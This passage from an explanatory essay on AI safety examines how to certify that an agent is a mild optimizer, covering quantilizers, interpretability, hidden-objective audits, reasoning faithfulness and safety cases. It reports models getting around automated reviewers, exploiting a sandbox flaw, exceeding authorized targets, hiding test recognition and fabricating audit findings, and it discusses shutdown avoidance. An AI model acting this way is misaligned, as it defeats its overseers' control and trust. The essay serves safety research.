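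Changing the threshold could also reveal the search order. If the tester sets the threshold above 1 in a simulation, no plan can pass, so the satisficer must examine every plan it can find. The tester can then see whether Z or P comes first, and therefore which one the satisficer would take.

A successful experiment would show that the variable controls the search on the menus tested, but it would not rule out a second mechanism that takes over when some plan's probability of success exceeds 0.999. To rule that out, the tester would have to understand the rest of the network well enough to know that nothing else can restart the search.

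### When several internal explanations fit

Internal evidence may not determine a unique explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Researchers first searched a network for circuits, parts that reproduce the network's behavior on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

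As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four gates brought no clear further reduction. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. Larger networks may behave differently from these toy ones, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects this ambiguity to disappear at scale must show why.

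Interventions eliminate explanations based on mere correlation, but they don't fully answer the objection. The 159 matches had already passed an intervention test, in which Méloux and colleagues changed internal values and checked that the network responded as the algorithm predicted.

A better reply is that a safety case may not need a unique explanation. Suppose a tester can't tell which of two groups of neurons stores the purchasing agent's threshold. The uncertainty is harmless if, under both explanations, the search stops at P no matter what comes after it on the menu. Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation is good enough if it predicts behavior and helps control it.

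Two explanations can both meet that standard, giving the same predictions for every intervention the tester tries, and still give different predictions for Z, an untested input. Analyzing the network's weights can avoid this problem, because the weights are the same for every input. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast their analysis of weights with explanations of language models that hold only for a particular prompt. A proof that no input can restart the search after P passes would cover Z, but would require a much more complete account of the network than theirs.

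### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditors usually look for an agent's goal rather than how it decides, but knowing the goal makes it easier to tell a satisficer's choices from a maximizer's.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included interpreting the model's internals, trying to provoke revealing behavior and searching the training data.

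Objectives that researchers plant may be easier for auditors to detect than ones that arise on their own. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training a model further on a narrow subject creates strong biases in its activations, which simple tools could use to identify the subject. An objective that developed gradually over a long and varied training run might leave no such obvious trace.

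Developers increasingly use AI systems as auditors. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models whose prompts contained hidden instructions. The trained model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms about ordinary models. But in earlier experiments that rewarded each investigation on its own, auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions they had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared pairs of investigations.

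Rosu and Wang also cite AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark on which automated auditing systems in use largely failed against models that researchers had hardened to resist them. These systems mostly question the target model and observe its responses, so much of their evidence is behavioral.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. If a purchasing agent evaluates P in its chain of thought, notes that P is above 95% and never mentions Q, the text looks like the log of a stopping rule. It is one only if it reflects the computation that produced the choice.

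OpenAI recognized this condition when it announced its o1 model in September 2024. In a passage quoted in a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, the company wrote that hidden reasoning could be used to monitor a model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". It added that it could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies, because the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered. An agent penalized in training for every mention of an extreme plan might stop writing about such plans but still consider them.

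*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) likewise described the opportunity to monitor reasoning as fragile. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions an overseer would like to answer, including whether a model's reasoning is "load-bearing" or a justification for an answer it had already settled on.

The agent's text may leave out a lot, since the models Heidari and colleagues studied rarely mentioned the tests they had recognized internally. An agent may also fail to follow the standards it writes down. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should measure its blocks again, then built its towers without doing so.

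A tester can check whether the agent's written reasoning affects its search by editing that reasoning. Suppose the purchasing agent has written that P succeeds with probability 0.97. The tester changes this to 0.94, changes the figure in the menu to match, and lets the agent continue. If the agent goes on to evaluate Q, the written figure probably influences the search. If it takes P anyway, the stated comparison with 0.95 probably didn't end the search. This test is easier than finding a threshold in the activations, but it can't rule out that the agent also evaluated Q without writing anything down.

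### Training history as evidence

The way developers trained an agent can make some internal procedures more likely than others. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact expression for how a trait spreads during reinforcement learning. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output, such as 1 if the agent stopped at the first acceptable plan and 0 if it kept searching. Let T be the average of s over all the agent's outputs, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability. The average of ω is 1, because probabilities must still add up to 1 after the step. The change in the trait is therefore:

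ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

The averages use the probabilities before the step. The trait spreads if the outputs that training makes more likely tend to have more of it, even if the trait isn't an explicit part of the reward. This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation needs a second term if the same output's trait score can change during training, as it might for a trait measured from activations.

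Suppose half of a purchasing agent's runs stop at P and half continue to Q. If a training step multiplies the probability of stopping by 0.98 and the probability of continuing by 1.02, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.98 − 0.5 = −0.01, and the share of runs that stop early falls from 50% to 49%. A reward of 1 for a full delivery and 0 otherwise favors continuing, because Q succeeds 99% of the time and P only 97%. Subtracting more than 0.02 for the extra search would favor stopping instead. A capped reward can therefore train an agent to stop satisficing unless it includes a large enough penalty for searching.

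Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt in the main experiment included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Estimates from the equation closely matched the measured change.

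The equation describes how a trait changes when the effect of training on output probabilities is already known. It can't be used to predict which procedure training will produce. If a satisficer and a maximizer give the same outputs on every training task, the reward favors neither. Which one training produces then depends on other factors, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model, where enough added variety makes reasoning about reward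 dominate even if it is rarer at the start. By the same logic, varied training might favor a general habit of maximizing rather than thresholds that suit only particular tasks, though neither work establishes this.

The evidence on actual models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempted replication on Olmo 3, an open model, that did not find the effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that training could favor. A tester who knew that training favored this family would still not know which of these motivations an agent had acquired.

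A record of training is least informative about options that training never included. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait could not spread if none of the possible outputs displayed it, however closely it was linked to reward. If no training task offered a plan like Z, training neither rewarded nor penalized choosing it, so the agent's response to Z depends on how its other habits generalize. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this kind of generalization in more than 100 training pipelines and more than 250 unfamiliar environments, because researchers lacked a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines its behavior in a new environment.

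## Certifying mild optimization by construction

A designer who writes an agent's decision procedure knows what it is without inferring it from choices, activations or training records. Suppose the company's programmers write a loop that examines plans in the order W, P, Q, Z and stops at the first one it estimates has at least a 0.95 probability of success. They can then prove that the agent never takes Z when P is available, as long as its estimate for P meets that threshold. The proof covers menus that nobody has offered, because it follows from the code.

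A hand-written search order only works for plans somebody has thought of. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that uses a probability distribution over actions instead of a list.

### Taylor's quantilizer

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as an experienced human buyer, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples an action from that fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

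Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines the quantilizer exactly. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a. If we sum D from the top of the ranking down, the cutoff is the action at which the total first reaches q. The quantilizer takes each action above the cutoff with probability D(a)/q, takes the cutoff action with the remaining probability, and never takes an action below the cutoff.

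In the table, human buyers choose plan Z, which takes control of a supplier's whole output, once in a million purchases.

| Plan | Probability of success | Human buyers | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0.97 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.99 | 0.099999 | 0.199998 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 |
| Z | 0.9999 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

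An agent that maximizes the probability of success would take Z every time. The buyers succeed 89.8% of the time, and the quantilizer succeeds 97.4% of the time with q = 0.5 and 99.0% with q = 0.1. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 makes Z ten times as likely and raises the success rate by less than 0.0001 percentage points.

### The bound and what it assumes

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, for any cost that is never negative. The proof first shows that the quantilizer's probability π(a) for any action a is at most D(a)/q. Actions above the cutoff have π(a) = D(a)/q, and actions below it have π(a) = 0, so both satisfy the bound. For the action at the cutoff, let m be the total base probability of the actions above it. Then π(a) = 1 − m/q = (q − m)/q. Since m + D(a) is at least q, q − m is at most D(a), so π(a) is again at most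 D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of action a. Multiplying both sides of π(a) ≤ D(a)/q by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

Nobody has to know what c is. It could be damage the designers never thought to measure, as long as actions drawn from the base distribution rarely cause it.

If c is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, the expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe. With a base rate of one in a million and q = 0.01, that probability is at most one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, a tester with only behavioral data would need about 30,000 catastrophe-free trials, drawn from the same distribution as in deployment, to support the same bound. The proof requires no trials of the quantilizer, but it assumes the base rate. Establishing the base rate by the same rule would take about 3 million catastrophe-free decisions by the buyers. A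 large company might have records of that many purchases, though it would have none for an agent it has not yet deployed. But the old purchases may be weak evidence of what buyers would do with powers they have never had.

Demski and Garrabrant also use the bound to set q, as the base distribution's average error divided by the risk the designer will accept. They doubt that designers will know either number, and they ask where trusted distributions would come from. They also caution that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

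### Many decisions in a row

The bound weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes again at every step. Each step can multiply the probability of a sequence of actions, relative to the base distribution, by up to 1/q, so T steps can multiply it by up to 1/q^T. With q = 0.1 and six steps, that factor is a million, so a catastrophe with a base rate of one in a million could become certain.

This worst case can happen. Suppose buyers sign an exclusive contract in 10% of months, independently, and six such contracts in a row give the company control of the market. Buyers would sign six in a row in one six-month period out of a million. If exclusive contracts score highest on the agent's utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 signs one every month, and the company controls the market after six months.

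The designer could instead apply the quantilizer once, to whole six-month plans. This keeps the factor at 10 but requires the agent to rank the plans in advance. If the agent decided month by month, the designer would need to set q to about 0.68 each month to keep the factor at 10, which leaves little room to improve on the buyers.

Another option is to assume that the harm from separate decisions adds up. If the decisions are independent, the expected total harm is then at most 1/q times the buyers' total, however many decisions there are. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes this approach to Markov decision processes with an unknown penalty in the reward function, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy. But the assumption is false for the exclusive contracts, because none of them does harm without the others.

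### A maximizer with a limit

A quantilizer is itself a maximizer, because it has the highest expected utility of any policy that gives each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. To reach that maximum, a policy must put as much probability as the limit allows on the best action, then on the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer assigns them.

The limit on probabilities is also equivalent to the bound on costs. A cost of 1 for one action and 0 for all others turns the bound into the limit for that action. A quantilizer therefore maximizes expected utility subject to the constraint that no nonnegative cost exceeds 1/q times its base level. If designers know nothing about the true cost except that a base policy keeps its expected value within some bound, they can't do better than to quantilize. The forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers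 this optimality result the important part of Taylor's work.

Taylor's proof certifies a limit on how likely a quantilizer is to take each action, but not that the quantilizer does no maximizing. A quantilizer's program contains a procedure that ranks every option, and the limit still holds.

### Hidden harms and hidden benefits

The bound covers costs alone, but designers usually care about the balance of costs and benefits. Carey divides an agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they left out. Suppose the implicit reward averages at least −k over the human demonstrations and is never above c. A quantilizer's expected performance is then at least its expected explicit reward minus:

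k/q + (1 − q)c/q

With k = 0.01, q = 0.1 and c = 0, the hidden loss is at most 0.1. If c is 0.5, the limit rises to 4.6, because people's unmeasured harms and benefits may cancel out, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and drop the benefits. For example, half of the buyers' orders might help a struggling supplier (worth 1 each) and half might hurt one (worth −1 each). The average is 0, but if the harmful orders score higher on the explicit reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 places only the harmful ones.

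Carey proves that if the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either imitation or ordinary maximizing has a better guarantee than quantilizing. In the forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that fully general autonomous tasks are best modeled with no limit in either direction, because ordinary actions can have complex effects far in the future. Carey leaves open whether realistic, important tasks meet Taylor's conditions.

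### Aiming for a range

A threshold satisficer can have a guarantee too. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that visits every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward reaches a threshold and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states have false observed rewards, the threshold is about 0.968 on a scale from 0 to 1. If at least 3.2% of states reach it, then at most about 3.2% of the agent's possible picks are false and the rest are worth at least 0.968, so the agent loses at most about 0.06 on average. A maximizer could get no true reward at all if it picked a false state with a perfect observed reward. But the satisficer has to visit every state first, which rules out environments where a single visit could be catastrophic.

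*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) replaces the utility function with a target range. The user picks one or more metrics, such as parts delivered or money spent, and states which expected totals are acceptable. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each.

The algorithm first works backward from the end of the task to find which expected totals the agent can still achieve from each state. With a single metric, it does this using two reference policies, one that minimizes the metric and one that maximizes it, since mixing the two can produce any expected total in between. The agent then repeats two steps:

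1. It picks a candidate action freely and gives that action a target range that is still achievable. If the range had to shift, the agent mixes in another action that pulls the average back into the original range.
2. It takes an action, observes the new state, and gives that state its own target range. The algorithm sets these ranges so that their average over all the possible new states, counting what the agent has just gained, stays within the action's range.

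Suppose the company wants an expected total of 95 to 105 parts from two orders, each of 0, 40 or 80 parts. The agent first orders 80, but half the time the supplier delivers only 40. The second order always arrives in full. After the first order, the agent can achieve any expected total from 60 to 140, and the company's target is in the middle of that range. The algorithm therefore sets the target for the second order at 35 to 45 parts, which is in the middle of what that order can add and as wide as the original target.

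| First delivery | Target range for the second order | Second order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 35 to 45 | 40 | 120 |
| 40 | 35 to 45 | 40 | 80 |

The average is 100, as the company wanted, but the company never gets between 95 and 105 parts. Dima and colleagues guarantee only the expected total. They suggest using the freedom in choosing actions to reduce the variation between runs.

The proof shows that the expected total lies in the target range whenever the reference policies can reach that range. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that the designer knows the probability of every transition. The computation is manageable, but when there are several metrics, Dima and colleagues have only experimental evidence that suitable reference policies can be found quickly.

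This agent has no reason to push the number of parts above the range, but it could reach the range by extreme means, such as taking control of the supplier and ordering 100 parts. Dima and colleagues propose choosing candidate actions by safety criteria, including how far they depart from a default policy and how unpredictable they would let the agent make its environment. They advise against fully maximizing any of these criteria because that could bring back the original problem.

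The user can also make an extreme event one of the metrics. For example, a target might require at least a 0.95 probability of full delivery and at most a 0.001 probability of a takeover. The guarantee then covers Z, but only because somebody included takeovers in the model.

If the upper end of the range is the highest achievable total, the agent starts as a satisficer that aims for at least a certain total. Its later target ranges may exclude the maximum, so it can avoid maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would. But it stores a maximizing policy and sometimes uses that policy's actions to stay on target, so an auditor who found the policy could easily mistake the agent for a maximizer.

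### When a network only approximates the design

These proofs apply to procedures that designers can write down, but the most capable AI agents are trained networks. Suppose a network learns to imitate a quantilizer, and the probability it gives any set of actions is within ε of the quantilizer's. The upper limit on the probability of catastrophe then rises from the base rate divided by q to the base rate divided by q, plus ε. If ε is 1%, a limit of one in 10,000 becomes roughly one in 100. Showing by tests alone that the network's error adds less than one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of trials, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

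Carey trained approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks by having networks imitate the demonstrations that scored highest on a flawed reward. One task rewarded moving right, and a reinforcement learning agent stayed on a hill to the right instead of driving to the finish line. Another rewarded leaning forward, and the agent leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to score points indefinitely.

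The quantilizers did better than these maximizing agents on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the leaning task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Only pinball met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. Carey points out that the networks learned from a sample of demonstrations instead of the full base distribution, and only approximated the distribution the theorem describes. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer has about 38 of the leaning task's 3,835 demonstrations to learn from.

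In a reply to a newsletter reader, Forethought called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. One way around it is to write the selection step as ordinary code instead of training the network to do it. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing N actions from the base distribution and taking the best of them, which it describes as almost as good as quantilizing. The agent can only take an action that appears among the N samples, so the probability that it takes action a is at most N × D(a). With N = 100 and a base rate of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is again at most one in 10,000. But if a trained network supplies the samples, the base rate is that network's own catastrophe rate, which someone has to measure.

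The post also compares quantilizing with a common method of training language models, which penalizes a model for moving away from its original policy. The penalty is usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average measure of how much two distributions differ. Because it is an average, the divergence can be small even when a rare action becomes far more likely. Raising a catastrophe's probability from one in a million to 1%, and scaling down all other probabilities to match, gives a divergence of only 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can have a divergence as high as 4.6, yet it never raises that probability above one in 10,000.

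Other methods for making agents cautious also lack a guarantee. Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for increasing or decreasing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. This would discourage the purchasing agent from taking over a supplier. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original method gives no formal guarantee on how often the agent will violate a safety requirement, and no principled way to set the penalty size for a desired level of safety.

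### Successors and power

A guarantee about an agent's program may not extend to agents it builds. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or creates a new agent. Armstrong argued that a satisficer may likewise accept becoming a maximizer. However, Demski and Garrabrant mention limited results on how an agent can trust a future self whose exact actions it cannot predict, and those results apply to satisficers that aim for a threshold.

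MIRI's summary of Taylor's work gives a partial answer for quantilizers. Delegating to a maximizer can be an effective way to satisfice, but it isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it. For example, if human buyers would launch an unrestricted maximizer once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. The bound offers little protection if buyers routinely hand difficult orders to optimizing software, because delegation is then common under the base distribution, and Taylor's limit on action probabilities does not apply to the software's own choices.

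Thresholds and random choice also do not remove an agent's tendency to keep its options open. Alex Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and the related *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) prove this for a wide range of decision rules, including satisficing and quantilizing from a uniform base distribution. Roughly, if one set of outcomes is several times as large as another, the agent favors the larger set under most ways of assigning a given set of utilities to the outcomes.

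Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. There are six ways to assign the utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 accepts only the outcome worth 1, and in four of the six cases it must stay on to get it. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.4 accepts two outcomes and picks one at random. In two cases both outcomes require staying on, and in the other four the agent is equally likely to stay on or switch off. So with the lower threshold, the agent is never more likely to switch off than to stay on.

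The theorem is about the number of possible goals, not which of them training would produce. It is also compatible with Taylor's bound. If buyers would resist replacement in one of every million decisions, a quantilizer that samples from their choices with q = 0.01 would resist in at most one of every 10,000. Sampling from a uniform distribution gives no such protection, so a quantilizer's safety comes from its base distribution and not from randomness itself.

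### The cost in performance

In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety researchers judged that neither satisficing nor quantilizing was likely to add enough safety to justify the lost performance. They expected that loss to be significant because these methods restrict an agent's planning and execution in every situation, including harmless ones. They had not measured the loss, and they noted that most methods of limiting optimization had not been tried on frontier systems. The main exception was training that optimizes only over a short horizon and relies on an overseer's approval of each step.

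Taylor's bound supports this pessimism for very hard tasks. If human buyers would cause a catastrophe once in a million attempts and find a successful plan once in 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can find a successful plan reliably and keep the risk of catastrophe to at most one in 10,000. If they would find a successful plan only once in 10 million attempts, q has to be about one in 10 million, and the bound gives no useful limit on the risk. A quantilizer is useful only where success is much more common than disaster in the base distribution, which is more likely for routine purchasing than for work that no human can do.

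### Proofs about what an agent does

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees that do not depend on how the agent decides. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the agent's outputs affect the world, and a verifier proves that the agent meets the specification according to the world model.

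The verifier can check each output instead of the whole agent. An uninterpretable network could propose purchases, and a separate program could approve only those that come with a proof that they meet the specification. The company would not need to know whether the network is a satisficer or a maximizer, since the guarantee would be the same for both.

Some specifications need only a very simple world model, or none. A program can enforce "never sign a contract for more than 20% of a supplier's output" by reading the contract and looking up one figure. But an agent could still corner the market through many small contracts with different suppliers. To rule that out, the verifier needs a model of how the contracts interact.

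Dalrymple and colleagues require that an agent be able, at least in principle, to satisfy the specification completely, so that the pressure to optimize can stop. This is not enough if the agent keeps trying to become more certain that it has succeeded, as with the AI that had to paint one car pink. A specification could avoid the problem by stating what probability of success is high enough, as a satisficer's threshold does, and by setting separate limits on the resources the agent may use.

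They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ordinary testing is at levels 1 and 2, and automated searches for inputs that cause failures are at levels 4 and 5. They consider only the top three levels strong enough. At level 8, the tester knows how much of the space of possible situations remains unchecked. Level 9 provides a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. They cite ChatGPT as an example of what testing can miss. It went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release.

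Even a perfect proof is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification over n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Guaranteeing a risk of at most one in 10,000 over 100 steps requires an ε of about one in a million, which is the same figure as the quantilizer's base rate and just as hard to establish.

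Critics may object that the world is too complex to model this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but it doesn't make an adequate model any easier to build. Because human behavior is hard to predict, they suggest that the model could list a set of possible behaviors and the verifier could check the specification against each one. For self-driving cars, they propose monitors that check during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a simpler backup system if they do not. Similarly, a purchasing agent could stop and ask a human when it meets a kind of contract its model does not cover.

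In 2024, proving even simple properties of software took a lot of specialized human work, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of it. AI systems have since become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This makes the verifier's work easier, but someone must still decide which plans count as extreme and establish that the world model is accurate enough to identify them.

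## What a safety argument can claim from each kind of evidence

A company that wants to deploy a purchasing agent is likely to have test records, a few findings about the agent's internals and a proof about one part of its code, but it will rarely have a proof that covers everything the agent might do. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until they retire the system.

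*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases for aircraft and reactors rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. An AI agent's behavior, however, can change with its prompt, further training or the software around it. The paper accepts many kinds of evidence, including test results, findings about a model's mechanisms, formal proofs and records from real use, but requires each case to state which claim the evidence supports. This matters for mildness because people can easily cite the same test record for claims of very different strength.

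### Three claims about one agent

After testing its purchasing agent, the company could make any of three claims.

| Claim | Evidence that can be enough | What the company must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| The agent behaved mildly in its tests | A full record of what it received and did | The record is complete, and the company judged correctly which actions were mild |
| The agent will behave mildly in this deployment | Tests of every situation it can meet, a large random sample of real situations, or a proven limit on its actions | Deployment brings nothing new, the agent does not treat tests differently, and the figures used in any proof are right |
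| The agent is a mild optimizer | Its program, or a nearly complete account of how its network chooses | Nothing outside that account can start a wider search |

Even a claim about past tests depends on what the testers recorded, the test conditions, and how much of the system they tested. If an agent orders P and also emails the supplier to ask for exclusive rights, it has not behaved mildly, but a tester who logs only the orders will miss the email. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target at a rate of 48%. The system card gives 55.4% for what appears to be the same test, run at maximum reasoning effort. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to clarify that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered only one key component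 of its monitoring system.

A claim about deployment depends mostly on its assumptions. Suppose 3,000 clean trials show that the agent fails on at most 0.1% of orders, provided that deployment resembles the tests, and the company is 90% sure that it does. If it does not, the trials give no limit at all. Even treating the 0.1% as certain, the company can say only that the chance of failure on an order is at most:

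0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.09%

Running ten times as many trials would lower this to 10.01%. Becoming 99% sure that deployment resembles the tests, perhaps by restricting what the agent can buy, would lower it to 1.1%.

The claim that the agent is a mild optimizer is about how it chooses plans. Knowing this helps predict what the agent will do with untested plans, but a mild optimizer won't always behave mildly, since a satisficer that examines Z first will take Z.

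The company might try to support this claim by pointing out that it rewarded the agent for mildness in training. Maier and colleagues explain why that is not enough. They divide the gap between a trained model and the best possible one into three errors, none of which can be negative:

- The network may be unable to represent the best policy.
- The training data may differ from real situations.
- Training may stop before it finds the best policy for those data.

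A model satisfies its training objective exactly only if all three errors are zero, which does not happen in practice. A safety case can allow small errors, because the agent only has to be mild enough. But the difference between training data and real situations is hard to dismiss as small, especially if the agent never had a plan like Z available in training.

### If two agents act alike, does the difference matter?

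A critic could object that a claim about an agent's procedure doesn't matter, because only behavior does harm. If an agent takes over a supplier's output, the supplier's other customers lose their parts whether the agent compared every plan or took the first one that passed. The economist Milton Friedman made the classic version of this argument in a 1953 essay, where he held that we should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. We can predict an expert billiards player's shots well by assuming that the player works out the angles with complicated formulas, even though the player does no such calculation. For the same reason, Friedman argued, economists may treat firms as if they maximized profits.

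This objection is right about agents that act alike in every possible situation, such as the satisficer and a maximizer of the full indicator reward. The critic can also argue that findings about an agent's internals matter only because they help predict its behavior. A company that rejected any agent containing a procedure for ranking plans would have to reject every quantilizer, despite the proven limit on what a quantilizer does.

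But testers can establish that two agents act alike only in the situations they tried, and the purchasing agent and its rival act differently when Z appears. That difference matters by Friedman's own standard, which is that a theory should predict things nobody has yet observed. If the billiards table had much slower cloth, a player who learned by practice would miss some shots at first, while one who really did calculate could put the new friction into the formulas, so we need to know which kind of player is at the table to predict the first few shots.

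In 2016, Franz Dietrich and Christian List argued more broadly that preferences and beliefs are real features of people because good explanations of behavior rely on them, much as electrons are real although physicists must infer them. They disagree with economists who regard a preference as only a summary of someone's choices. They also reject the view that economists should explain behavior by brain processes instead of mental states.

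An agent's threshold could be real in the same sense, even if no single neuron stores it. A tester could use it to explain why the agent stopped at P yesterday and to predict when it will stop tomorrow. The tester therefore has good reason to ask whether an agent has a threshold and to look beyond its choices for the answer, but this does not show that any particular agent has one.

The critic's objection still holds when a company can restrict deployment to options it has tested. Santos-Grueiro describes the limits of behavioral testing as limits on what a tester can infer, not on what anyone can enforce. Suppose ordinary code forwards only orders for the tested plans, W, P and Q, in fixed quantities, and the agent has no other way to act. If those orders are harmless in any combination, the company doesn't need to know whether the agent is a satisficer.

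The safety case then depends on whether the agent can get around the restriction, which needs separate evidence. OpenAI tested how its models respond when an automated reviewer blocks an action as unsafe. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that during external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

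### One extreme choice against many moderate ones

The claim that an agent never takes an extreme plan when a moderate one would do covers every situation the agent could face. Observing moderate choices can't prove it, however many there are, though a single extreme choice where a moderate one would have done is enough to refute it.

The asymmetry remains when agents sometimes make mistakes and the evidence is only probabilistic. Suppose a tester offers both P and Z in each of a series of independent trials. A mild agent chooses Z by mistake once in 1,000 trials, and an immoderate agent chooses it once in ten. If the agent chooses Z, the odds that it is immoderate rise by a factor of 0.1/0.001 = 100. If it chooses P, the odds that it is mild rise by a factor of only 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. One choice of Z therefore offsets about 44 choices of P. If the tester doesn't offer Z, both agents choose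 moderately and the trial provides no evidence.

An extreme choice is weaker evidence about the agent's procedure or goals, because incompetence can also produce one. An agent that types 100,000 when it means to order 100 parts may buy up the national stock without having looked for an extreme plan. GPT-4o mini lost points in the BioBlue tests when it consumed far more than its target, which suggests that it malfunctioned rather than looked for an extreme plan.

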